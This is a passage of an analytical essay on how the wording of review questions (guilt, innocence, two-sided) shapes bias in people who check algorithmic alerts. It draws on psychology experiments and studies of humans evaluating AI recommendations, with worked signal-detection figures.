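Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often the quickest way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong. Take the hypothesis built into an alert system, that people who meet its criteria are guilty. It can fail because some flagged people are innocent or because some unflagged people are guilty. Call the share of flagged people who are innocent z⁺ and the share of unflagged people who are guilty z⁻. If p(t) is the base rate in the whole population and p(h) is the share of people the system flags, then

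$$z^{+}=1-\frac{p(t)}{p(h)}+z^{-}\,\frac{1-p(h)}{p(h)}$$

When the system flags about as many people as are guilty, p(h) equals p(t) and the equation shrinks to

$$z^{+}=z^{-}\,\frac{1-p(t)}{p(t)}$$

With a base rate of 1 per cent, checking a flagged person is 99 times as likely to expose a mistake as checking an unflagged one. The gap is wider in the earlier worked example, where the system flags far more people than are guilty. There, 86.1 per cent of flagged people are innocent, while 0.2 per cent of unflagged people are guilty. An auditor who wants to know quickly whether the criteria are any good should start with the flagged cases.

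The advice changes if the auditor cares mainly about the guilty people the system misses. In Klayman and Ha's example of a serious communicable disease, the people worth re-examining are those who tested negative. The advice also changes when the property is common, because a base rate above one half reverses the inequality. Klayman and Ha argue that most hypotheses people test concern rare things, which may be why the habit persists.

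Unlike the auditor, a reviewer doesn't choose which person to examine, only which facts to look for. Looking for facts that are likely if the person is guilty is a positive test, and it is still reasonable provided that those facts are less likely if the person is innocent. Suppose that, among the 5,750 flagged passengers, 60 per cent of the guilty and 50 per cent of the innocent paid cash. Learning that a passenger paid cash then raises the chance of guilt from 13.9 to only 16.2 per cent. Finding a fact that is true of 60 per cent of the guilty but only 5 per cent of the innocent would be much more useful, because it would raise the chance from 13.9 to 66 per cent.

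Looking for the facts that triggered the alert is especially unhelpful, for the same reason that the Fargo detective learned so little from his second comparison of faces.

People search better in some settings than in others. In another of Wason's tasks, people tested the rule that a card with a vowel on the front has an even number on the back by choosing which of four cards, showing E, K, 4 and 7, to turn over. Only E and 7 can expose a violation, but people usually picked E alone or E and 4. Klayman and Ha describe a version by Griggs and Cox in which the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 19. People were then much more likely to check the beer drinkers and the under-19s, apparently because the setting made it obvious what would break the rule.

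Relabelling the answers also helped in the number task. Klayman and Ha report that Tweney and colleagues (1980) kept Wason's rule but, instead of answering yes or no, called the triples that obeyed it DAX and all the others MED. People proposed even fewer triples that they expected to fail. But they solved the problem far more often, because they treated MED as a second hypothesis and looked for examples of it too.

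This suggests that a two-sided question might work better if it names a specific innocent explanation. A reviewer asked "Is this laundering, or a family sending money home?" has two things to look for, rather than the one in "Is this laundering or not?" This extrapolates from a number puzzle, though, and a real customer may have an innocent explanation that nobody thought to name.

### Interviewers with a trait to test for

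*Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978) reports the founding experiments on this kind of search in judgements of people. Snyder and Swann told 58 women at the University of Minnesota that they would interview a stranger. Half had to find out whether the stranger was an extravert, and half whether the stranger was an introvert. Each woman chose 12 questions from a list of 26.

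Student judges had already sorted the list of questions. They classed eleven as questions people would typically ask a known extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" They classed ten as questions for a known introvert, such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?", and the other five as neutral.

Women testing whether a stranger was an extravert chose more extravert questions, and women testing for introversion chose more introvert ones. Both differences, calculated from the published test statistics, were about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Half the women had been told that a personality test had identified the stranger as an extravert or introvert, while the others had no reason to believe the description. The two groups' choices did not differ noticeably, so people did not have to believe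 the hypothesis for it to affect which questions they chose.

Snyder and Swann's results with interviewers suggest that a guilt question can bias even a reviewer who has an open mind about the alert.

Snyder and Swann ran two follow-up experiments, each with 30 women, to see whether interviewers would stop favouring questions that fitted the hypothesis they were testing. In one, interviewers were told that the stranger belonged to a sorority of 30 women, of whom either 7 or 23 were extraverts. Those given the lower figure rated the stranger as less likely to be an extravert (3.8 against 5.0 on a six-point scale), but they chose much the same questions as those given the higher one. In the other experiment, Snyder and Swann offered $25 for the most revealing set of questions. The choices of interviewers testing for extraversion and those testing for introversion still differed by at least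 a full standard deviation, and only two of the 30 women picked equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

Snyder and Swann also had 40 interviewers put their chosen questions to 40 other students. Twelve judges then listened to recordings of only the answers, without knowing what the interviewers were testing. The questions had drawn out evidence for the trait being tested, and the judges rated the people tested for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic. On all ten rating scales combined, the difference was about 0.7 standard deviations (p = .04).

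The weakness of these experiments is the list of questions interviewers chose from. A question about livening up a party assumes that the person does so, and both extraverts and introverts tend to go along with the assumption. Klayman and Ha conclude that the interviewers' mistake was choosing questions that couldn't distinguish the two types, rather than looking for the trait they were testing. They cite later studies in which people had better questions available and chose reasonably informative ones. People still preferred questions to which "yes" would support the hypothesis, such as "Are you shy?" for a suspected introvert, but someone who isn't shy can truthfully answer "no" to that question.

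The size of Snyder and Swann's effect is therefore a poor guide for alert review. A bank record doesn't become more suspicious because a reviewer looks at it, and a reviewer who searches for transfers to a shell company may find none. Their study is more comparable to cases where a reviewer phones a customer or an officer stops a passenger. An officer who asks "Why did you avoid paying by card?" instead of "How did you pay for the ticket?" is already assuming that the passenger avoided using a card.

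A loaded question can also affect people who only overhear it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that observers assume a questioner has some basis for asking, so they treat the question as evidence. A reviewer who reads "What indicates that this customer is laundering money?" may reasonably infer that somebody has already found an indication, even if the software shows the same question with every file.

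The legal presumption of innocence also gives people a hypothesis to test. Helgeson and Shaver (1990) studied it this way in *Presumption of Innocence: Congruence Bias Induced and Overcome*. Congruence bias is a preference for questions whose answer will be yes if the hypothesis is true, and it is closely related to the positive test strategy. As the subtitle indicates, they regarded the bias as something a task can both produce and remove. On this view, telling a reviewer to presume innocence changes the starting point of the search without making the search neutral. That may be the purpose of the presumption, since the law puts the burden of proof on the accuser.

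### Suspects who look guilty because someone expected it

Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, studied the same problem using crime instead of personality. They paired 104 psychology students as interrogators and suspects. Half the suspects were guilty of a mock theft and half were innocent. Separately, the researchers led half the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty and the other half that most were innocent. Each of the four combinations of expectation and actual guilt or innocence had 13 pairs.

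Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. According to *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, they pressed particularly hard when the suspect was innocent. A plausible reason is that innocent people keep denying the accusation, and an interrogator sure of their guilt takes each denial as a reason to press harder.

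Another 78 students then each listened to recordings of four interrogations, one from each combination. Some heard only the interrogators, some only the suspects and some both. The listeners tended to judge suspects guilty when the interrogator had presumed their guilt. Kassin and colleagues argue that this happened because the listeners did not allow for how the interrogator's tactics had shaped the suspect's behaviour.

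The interrogators in this experiment differed in their beliefs about suspects in general, but they were not given differently worded questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of an alert than the effect of a review question. An officer who hears that the system is usually right may treat a passenger more harshly, and the passenger may become flustered. The next official, who reads only "evasive under questioning", has the same problem as the listeners. With 13 pairs in each group, the finding about innocent suspects is also less certain than the overall effect of expecting guilt.

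### Committing to a suspect halfway through a file

Most alert reviewers read files and never meet the suspect, so the closest laboratory task is reading a police file. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises an early paper by Barbara O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth. Participants read a file that pointed to an obvious suspect. Halfway through, they had to say who they thought the murderer was, and nearly everyone named that suspect. The second half presented stronger evidence against another person, but participants still tended to suspect the first. In a second experiment, participants who had to explain why their suspect might be innocent showed less bias.

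In *Prime Suspect*, O'Brien (2009) compared people who named a suspect partway through the file with people who read to the end before naming anyone. Those who named a suspect early were more inclined to interpret later evidence as pointing to that person's guilt and to choose further lines of inquiry that focused on them. Having to say what counted against their hypothesis reduced the bias, but naming additional suspects did not, perhaps because people can list two alternatives without taking either seriously.

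An alert resembles the halfway question, except that the software selects the suspect, before the reviewer has read anything. This might weaken the bias, because the reviewer hasn't publicly committed to the choice, or strengthen it, because the reviewer never reads the evidence without a suspect in mind. O'Brien's experiments can't show which of these happens.

Police officers appear to show a similar pattern. *Guilty until proven innocent* (FIU News, 2018) reports research by the psychologist Steve Charman in which officers who thought a suspect was guilty also rated further evidence as more incriminating. This correlation could arise because some officers judge everything more harshly, but it at least suggests that experience doesn't remove the pattern.

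It is uncertain how far these findings extend to long investigations. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, object that most experiments on confirmation bias use abstract tasks with only a few items of evidence, unlike police work or financial analysis. This objection applies less to O'Brien's police file than to number triples, and it may matter less for alert files, many of which are short. Meterko, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Criminal Investigations, Cognitive Bias, and Wrongful Convictions*, ask whether the order in which investigators discover evidence affects how they assess all of it.

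### Awarding custody and denying it

In the experiments so far, people had a hypothesis or a belief about the person. Eldar Shafir proposed that the verb in a question could change how people weigh evidence even when they have neither. In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), he asked 170 people to imagine serving on the jury in a custody case with two parents and one child. Parent A was average in income, health, working hours, rapport with the child and social life. Parent B earned more and was very close to the child, but travelled a lot for work and had an extremely active social life and minor health problems.

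Some participants decided which parent should be awarded sole custody, and the others decided which parent should be denied it. With only two parents, awarding custody to one is the same as denying it to the other, so the shares awarding and denying custody to Parent B should add up to 100 per cent. But 64 per cent of the first group awarded custody to Parent B and 55 per cent of the second group denied it, a total of 119 per cent.

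Shafir's explanation was that people look for reasons that suit the task. Strengths are reasons to award custody and weaknesses are reasons to deny it, and Parent B had more of both. If this were a general rule, alert reviewers asked "Which of these customers should we clear?" would look for regular wages, while those asked "Which should we investigate?" would look for odd transfers in the same accounts. The wording would most affect customers whose records contain many reassuring and many suspicious details.

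The custody result did not replicate in *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), in which laboratories in many countries repeated well-known psychology experiments. Among the 7,901 people given the custody problem, 45.5 per cent of those asked which parent to award custody chose Parent B, as did 47.6 per cent of those asked which parent to deny it, a total of 93. The effect was small (d = −0.13) but clearly in the opposite direction from what Shafir's theory predicts.

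A single custody problem might no longer work as it once did, because attitudes to working parents have changed. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) addressed that objection in *Accentuation and Compatibility* by repeating all eight of Shafir's original problems with 1,026 participants. Two problems showed effects like the original, two showed the opposite effect and four showed no effect. The overall effect was d = −0.01 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), compared with 0.32 in Shafir's data.

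They found more support for the accentuation hypothesis, a rival idea from Douglas Wedell. He proposed in 1997 that people feel a greater need to justify choosing an option than rejecting one, so choosing exaggerates whatever preference they already have. The word "award" would then help an option with marked strengths and weaknesses if people like it overall and hurt it if they don't. That fits the direction of both custody results, because most of Shafir's participants awarded custody to Parent B and most of those in *Many Labs 2* did not.

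Only a modest version of the original claim remains. The verb may change decisions in particular cases, but nobody should count on "clear" to make reviewers notice strengths or "investigate" to make them notice weaknesses. The experiments also had people compare two options, whereas someone reviewing alerts normally judges one person at a time and can dismiss every alert in the queue. A bank that ranks customers for investigation has a task closer to that of Shafir's jurors.

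### Agreeing with the statement on the screen

A question can also influence the answer of someone who has hardly looked at the evidence. People tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence or yes-saying. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, Schuman and Presser (1981) report that about 60 per cent of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In another group, about 57 per cent agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. When a third group had to choose between the two, about 46 per cent blamed individuals.

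In *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser (2010) report that across ten studies, on average, 52 per cent of people agreed with a statement but only 42 per cent disagreed with its opposite. The simplest explanation for this 10-point gap would be that one person in ten agrees with any statement.

Politeness and deference explain some yes-saying. Another explanation is that people start by looking for reasons to agree and, if they are tired or uninterested, stop when they find one. If so, yes-saying is partly a positive test that ends early, and it should be worst where reviewers have long queues.

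Suppose the reviewer from the first worked example, who judges nine in ten guilty people and nine in ten innocent people correctly, also agrees automatically with the statement on the screen in one case in ten, a rate borrowed from the survey figure. If the screen shows "This activity is suspicious", the reviewer wrongly confirms about 941 of the 4,950 wrong alerts and wrongly dismisses 72 of the 800 correct ones. If it shows "This activity is legitimate", the numbers are about 446 and 152. Sensitivity (d′) is 2.22 with either statement, compared with 2.56 for a reviewer who never answers automatically. The criterion is −0.23 with the first statement and +0.23 with the second.

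A tendency to agree with any statement would therefore reduce wrongful confirmations when the statement says the person is innocent, without making reviewers better at recognising innocent people. The 10 per cent figure is only a placeholder, because it comes from people giving opinions on subjects that many had never thought about. A trained reviewer with a file might agree much less readily, and a reviewer who sees the same screen 200 times a day might agree more readily. Asking reviewers to choose between two stated explanations, as Schuman and Presser asked their third group to do, leaves no single statement to agree with.

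### Considering the opposite

*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) is the source of the usual remedy for a one-sided search. The participants were Stanford students who strongly favoured or strongly opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. In earlier research with the same materials, students on each side had found the study they agreed with more convincing and said their views had become more extreme.

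Some students in the new experiment were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but this didn't help. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This group showed neither the lopsided ratings nor the hardening of views. In a second experiment, which used Snyder and Swann's interview task, prompting people to consider the opposite also corrected the bias more than telling them to be fair.

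Perhaps the more useful result for people who write review screens is that the plain appeal to fairness failed. A reminder to "consider all evidence objectively" is easy to add and looks responsible, but people who weigh evidence unevenly usually think they are already being fair. The instruction that worked gave them a specific comparison to make. A version for alerts might be "Would this cash payment look suspicious if the software had not flagged the passenger?"

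Considering the opposite differs from answering an innocence question, although people often treat the two as interchangeable. A reviewer who considers the opposite thinks about innocence when about to uphold an alert and about guilt when about to dismiss one. An innocence question pushes reviewers towards innocence in both cases, so it could correct a reviewer who is about to uphold an alert but make one who is about to dismiss it more one-sided. After a thousand wrong alerts, many reviewers are probably already inclined to dismiss the next one.

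Prompts to consider the other side do not always work. In research on mock jurors, early leanings towards guilt or innocence affected how people interpreted later, ambiguous evidence, without their realising it. Asking them to play devil's advocate on each item did not reduce the effect, perhaps because it is too easy to argue a side on request without meaning it.

*What happened and what proves you wrong* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) tested brief instructions for police investigations that asked people to reconstruct events from the evidence and look for facts that would prove them wrong. The paper reports signs of a broader shift towards objective reasoning, but leaves to future research whether better reasoning leads to more accurate outcomes. Much of this work leaves the same question open. A reviewer who writes down three innocent explanations has searched more widely, but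 may have changed only their threshold for judging a case suspicious, without getting better at telling innocent cases from problematic ones.

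## Guilt, innocence and two-sided questions compared

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly gives reviewers of flagged people either a guilt question or an innocence question and compares their decisions. That includes experiments on fraud alerts, police matches, travel screening and exam proctoring, where software flags students who may be cheating. Such an experiment could still exist in a trade journal or a bank's internal files. For now, anyone choosing a wording has to reason about its likely effect and draw on experiments that varied something else.

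### Four questions about one passenger

Take the passenger who paid cash for a roundabout flight and checked no bag, and suppose the software flagged this person as a possible drug courier. The same file could come with any of these questions:

- Guilt question: "What evidence is there that this passenger is a courier?"
- Innocence question: "What evidence is there that this passenger has an innocent reason to travel?"
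- Neutral question: "Do you uphold or dismiss this alert?"
- Two-sided question: "Write down the evidence for and against this alert, then uphold or dismiss it."

This example uses invented numbers to predict the effects of the three questions. A passenger's file may contain one sign of guilt, such as earlier trips on a smuggling route, and one sign of innocence, such as a hospital appointment at the destination. The sign of guilt appears in the files of 60 per cent of guilty passengers and 10 per cent of innocent ones. The sign of innocence appears in the files of 70 per cent of innocent passengers and 20 per cent of guilty ones, since some couriers arrange a cover story. The two signs are independent within each group, and a reviewer who looks for a sign always finds it if it is there.

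A reviewer asked the guilt question looks for the earlier trips and upholds the alert if they are there, so the hit rate is 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent.

A reviewer asked the innocence question looks for the appointment and dismisses the alert if they find it. The question doesn't specify what to do if there is no appointment. One reviewer may decide that a passenger with no innocent explanation must be guilty, and uphold the alert. Another may think that an accusation still needs proof, and uphold the alert only if they find the earlier trips.

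The table applies these rules to the 800 guilty and 4,950 innocent people from the first worked example.

| Question and rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrongful confirmations | Wrongful dismissals | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt question: uphold if there is a sign of guilt | 60% | 10% | 495 | 320 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Innocence question: uphold if there is no sign of innocence | 80% | 30% | 1,485 | 160 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
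| Innocence question: uphold only if there is also a sign of guilt | 48% | 3% | 149 | 416 | 1.83 | 0.97 |
| Two-sided question: dismiss only if the signs all point to innocence | 92% | 37% | 1,832 | 64 | 1.74 | −0.54 |

A reviewer with the two-sided question looks for both signs but still has to decide how to combine them. The last row describes a suspicious reviewer. A cautious one would uphold the alert only when the file had the sign of guilt and lacked the sign of innocence, which gives the same decisions as in the third row. For both reviewers, using both signs produces a higher d′ than using either alone. But the question doesn't set the criterion, so the number of wrongful confirmations can be 149 with a cautious reviewer or 1,832 with a suspicious one.

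The gain in d′ also depends on the reviewer having time for both searches. If a reviewer who has to look for two things finds each only half the time, the cautious version of the two-sided question has a hit rate of 27 per cent, a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent and a d′ of 1.23. That d′ is lower than the one the guilt question gave with a single thorough search.

The neutral question leaves the reviewer to choose what to look for. The alert already suggests guilt, so if people follow the positive test strategy, most will look for signs of guilt and the neutral question will have much the same effect as the guilt question. A reviewer who has dismissed many false alerts may instead look first for the usual innocent explanation. Judgements should therefore vary most between reviewers when the question is neutral.

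### When no innocent explanation turns up

In the table, the innocence question leads to either 149 or 1,485 wrongful confirmations, although every reviewer reads the same words. The number depends on the burden of proof, meaning which side loses when evidence is missing. People usually recommend an innocence question to protect the flagged person. It does direct reviewers to look for facts that could clear that person, but it can also suggest that the person needs to be cleared.

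Treating a missing explanation as some evidence of guilt isn't irrational. In the example, 640 of the guilty and 1,485 of the innocent have no sign of innocence in their files, so the chance that such a passenger is guilty is

$$\frac{640}{640+1{,}485}\approx 30.1\%$$

This is more than double the 13.9 per cent for flagged passengers in general, but it is not proof of guilt, since seven in ten passengers in this group are innocent.

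A missing innocent explanation is much weaker evidence of guilt when the file contains little information. A booking record, for example, may not show why somebody is travelling. If it shows an innocent reason for only 20 per cent of innocent passengers and 5 per cent of guilty ones, finding no reason raises the chance of guilt only from 13.9 to 16.1 per cent. A reviewer who upholds every unexplained alert would still wrongly confirm 3,960 of the 4,950 alerts on innocent passengers. An innocence question is therefore most dangerous where the agency holds little information about people's ordinary lives.

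Angela Lipps's case shows that the value of asking about innocence depends heavily on what evidence the reviewer can check. If the Fargo detective had looked for signs of innocence in her photos, he might have found nothing and taken that as further support for the match. Asking about innocence would have helped if it had led him to check her bank records.

A designer can reduce the ambiguity by stating the burden of proof separately: "Look for an innocent explanation. If you find none, uphold the alert only if other evidence shows guilt." Another option is to ask "Does the evidence rule out an innocent explanation?" Missing information then counts in the passenger's favour, because it can't rule anything out. Both versions increase wrongful dismissals, which rise from 160 to 416 in the table when the burden stays on the accuser.

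A guilt question has a milder form of the same problem. Most people would dismiss the alert if they looked for evidence of guilt and found none, but some may assume there was a good reason for the flag and uphold it anyway.

### What a direct test would have to separate

An experiment that compared only a guilt question with an innocence question could not separate the effect of what reviewers search for from the effect of the burden of proof. If the innocence question increased wrongful confirmations, researchers could not tell whether reviewers had searched badly or had treated finding no evidence of innocence as guilt. A better design would independently vary which evidence reviewers look for and what the instructions tell them to do if they find none. It would also record what reviewers opened and wrote down.

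The number of reviewers required depends mostly on the size of the effect. For a standard test (80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level), the number of independent judgements of innocent people needed for each wording is roughly

$$n=7.84\times\frac{F_1(1-F_1)+F_2(1-F_2)}{(F_1-F_2)^2}$$

where F₁ and F₂ are the two false-alarm rates. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes 196 such judgements. If each reviewer judges 20 innocent people, and judgements by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the experiment needs about 29 reviewers per wording. Detecting a rise from 10 to 13 per cent takes about 257 per wording. A dramatic shift in the burden of proof should therefore be cheap to detect, while a modest but costly one could escape any experiment of ordinary size.

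### Picking people out or crossing them off

The closest experiments on wording come from stereotype research. In *Framing Discrimination*, Hugenberg, Bodenhausen and McLain (2006) compared people who decided which members of a set to include with people who decided which to exclude. The set contained male and female politicians in one study, and African American and European American basketball players in two others.

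People who worked by exclusion found it harder to tell individual members of stereotyped groups apart, and they set thresholds that differed more between groups. In the terms used for alerts, the instruction changed both d′ and c, by different amounts across groups.

Reviewers asked to clear the innocent from a list of flagged passengers are doing an exclusion task, while asking them whom to stop makes it an inclusion task. If the result carries over, innocent passengers from a group that people associate with smuggling could be less likely to be cleared under exclusion. The overall false-alarm rate might not show this. If exclusion raised the rate from 10 to 15 per cent for one group and lowered it from 10 to 5 per cent for another of the same size, the average would stay at 10 per cent.

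The participants weren't judging suspects, and no algorithm had flagged anyone. Shafir's custody experiment also varied whether people were asked to select or reject an option, and his result failed to replicate, so this result needs independent replication before an agency relies on it. Anyone testing wording could also record errors by group with little extra effort.

### Taking the recommendation away

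A designer could keep the question and remove the verdict that comes with it. Benk and Miller tested this idea in a paper published in March 2026, which opens with two imaginary forensic analysts, Laura and Sergio. Laura's system suggests a matching suspect, highlights supporting evidence and gives a high confidence score. Sergio's system makes no suggestion but has tools for exploring ambiguities and other interpretations. Benk and Miller call Laura's system recommendation-driven and Sergio's hypothesis-driven.

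The opening scene is forensic, but in the experiment 290 British adults solved word puzzles. They saw 16 words at a time, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. Accepting a false theme counted as a false alarm and rejecting a real one as a miss. Each person did ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it.

Benk and Miller randomly divided people into five groups. A control group had no AI help. One group saw the AI's yes-or-no recommendation, another saw it with an explanation and cues about uncertainty, and another had the recommendation and a tool for exploring alternative interpretations. The hypothesis-driven group explored the evidence without a recommendation. GPT-4 produced the AI's outputs, which the researchers calibrated to be right 70 per cent of the time.

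The groups differed significantly in their criterion (c), but not in overall accuracy or d′. The next table shows how far each group's c lay from the control group's baseline of 1.16, and the hit and false-alarm rates it would imply for someone with a d′ of 1 (assumed here to show the scale of the effect).

| Help from the AI | Difference in c | Implied hit rate | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
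| None (control group) | baseline | 25.5% | 4.8% |
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | 37.4% | 9.3% |
| Recommendation and alternatives | −0.21 | 32.6% | 7.4% |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) | 28.4% | 5.8% |

People in every group still demanded a good deal of evidence. But on these assumptions, a recommendation with an explanation would nearly double the false-alarm rate. Whether that is bad depends on the task. A reviewer with a c of 1.16 misses most real themes, so lowering c a little could help if real and false themes are equally common. When most alerts are wrong, the extra false alarms matter more.

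The group most relevant to two-sided questions saw a recommendation and could also explore alternatives. Its criterion was about as low as that of the group that saw only a recommendation. Perhaps inviting people to consider other readings does little once they have seen a recommendation. But people may also find it easier to ignore a tool than a question they have to answer in writing, in which case a two-sided question would be more likely to affect their judgement.

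The advantage of withholding the recommendation is less certain than the paper suggests. The recommendation group differed significantly from the control group and the hypothesis-driven group didn't, but that doesn't establish that these two groups differed from each other. The gap between them is 0.10, or about 1.7 standard errors if the groups were of similar size, which could easily be chance. Only the gap between the hypothesis-driven group and the group that saw both a recommendation and explanations, at 0.25, is clearly too large to be chance.

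People also took longer without a recommendation, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation. An agency that adopted the slower design would need more staff or have to accept longer queues.

People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their criteria significantly between practice and test, while the control and hypothesis-driven groups did not. This happened within twenty puzzles, so it is hard to guess where a reviewer's criterion would settle after months with the same system.

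Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity (d′) but not the criterion (c). Their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this sort of puzzle. Finding that knowledge doesn't predict people's criterion is also weaker than showing that a recommendation shifts experts' criterion as far as novices'. The result is still a reason not to assume that training in fraud or forensics will prevent the shift. It isn't direct evidence about wording, since the groups had different information and tools but judged the same thing.

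### Hearing the case for both answers

An experiment with language models comes closer to a two-sided review. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how well people check the answers of an AI system that knows more than they do. They told participants that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, choosing between two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave an answer and a probability, talked to a chatbot for as long as they liked, then gave a final answer and probability. The researchers had already asked the AI each question directly, and they chose each person's four questions so that the AI had answered exactly three correctly.

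Half the participants first read two arguments that the AI had written, one for each answer. With a two-sided question, reviewers have to find both cases themselves. An alert system could easily generate a similar pair of arguments, one for dismissal and one for suspicion.

The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People who read them scored 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for those who did not and 75 per cent for the AI alone. Without any help, participants had scored 55 per cent.

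Reading both arguments made people defer less to the AI. Someone who began at 50 per cent and moved by the average amount would finish about 74 per cent confident in the AI's answer after reading both arguments, and 83 per cent confident without them. When the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < .001), though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

If the arguments changed nothing on questions where the AI was right, the whole four-point difference in overall accuracy came from the quarter of questions where it was wrong, and accuracy on those questions differed by about 16 points. Where 86 per cent of alerts are wrong, the same 16-point gain would raise overall accuracy by almost 14 points. This projection is shaky, because the participants knew that the AI was usually right and would surely have treated a mostly wrong system differently.

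It is also unclear whether the arguments made people more discerning. Recchia and colleagues tested whether the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, and found no significant effect. The pattern could therefore be mostly a general reluctance to agree with the AI, which is closer to a change in criterion. But a pure change in criterion should have made people less accurate when the AI was right, and Recchia and colleagues found no such loss. They cite an experiment that did find one, with weaker language models as judges.

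People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, with an average Brier score of 0.376, against 0.329 for the other group. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group usually deferred with confidence to a system that was usually right. If most alerts were wrong, the Brier score would heavily penalise confident deference.

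Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the chatbot gave the right answer when they asked. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. People who review alerts often can't question the software this way, and a risk score gives them no series of statements to check for contradictions.

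### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and access to outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, updated the probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before deciding. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time.

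Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second of the study's two waves, in which participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, without noticing that the crucial claim was false. A bank reviewer could similarly become more confident that a transfer was laundering after confirming that it took place, that the amount was unusual and that the recipient was abroad, even though none of these facts was in dispute.

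Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Easily found websites may also be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. To separate these possibilities, people would need to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer. A small extra group of ten did so and got 73 per cent right, about the same as everyone else, but ten people are too few to settle the matter. Two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored lower than nearly all of them.

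Half the main participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help people check its answer. In the published example, the AI had chosen between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The questions about what the two disputed words meant were high priority, and the question about whether some other translation would be better was low priority.

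The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with a list and 74 per cent without (p = .19). In the first wave, people with a list did slightly but significantly worse. In an unplanned analysis, people with a list moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as people without one, but less far towards its right answers.

Specialists who checked the lists thought that only about 40 per cent of the questions were likely to help a layperson's research. Before using AI-written review questions, an agency should at least have investigators judge which questions could distinguish a guilty person from an innocent one. The experiment varied whether people had extra questions, so it can't show how a good list phrased towards guilt would compare with one phrased towards innocence.

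### Loan evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. They varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, and the size of the improvement varied between the four conditions.

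In an ASU News interview about the study, Tian Lu, one of the three researchers, said they encouraged disagreement by varying whether evaluators could see the signals behind the AI's recommendation. The study therefore can't show that telling reviewers to challenge an alert improves their decisions, although the article, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, introduces it by saying that loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations.

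Lu says that showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale made their disagreements with it more selective, but not substantially more frequent. They were more likely to overrule the algorithm when its reasons seemed inconsistent, and those decisions were more likely to be improvements. Too much disagreement made results worse. Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not better results.

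In lending, rejecting someone who would have repaid resembles a wrongful confirmation, and approving someone who later defaults resembles a wrongful dismissal. According to Lu, collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals, though a small increase remains possible. A lower criterion for approval would normally increase both good and bad approvals, so this pattern suggests better discernment.

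The loan study suggests asking reviewers, "Are the reasons for this alert consistent with each other and with the file?" An alert that gives both a cash payment and a foreign payment card as reasons for suspecting the same ticket would fail that check. An alert that lists a customer's regular salary as an unexplained deposit might also fail. The question is specific and doesn't ask the reviewer to prove innocence, but it would be useless against an alert whose reasons were consistent, accurate and equally true of thousands of innocent people.

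Loan evaluators were also correcting an algorithm that Lu calls highly accurate, so most of the benefit came from a small number of cases. By contrast, most of the alerts that reviewers of rare crimes receive are wrong, so a rule that they should rarely disagree with the algorithm would work badly for them.

### Reviewers who hesitate to accuse

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found a task in which people often did not side with the machine. People who worry about guilt questions usually assume that reviewers are already inclined to side with it.

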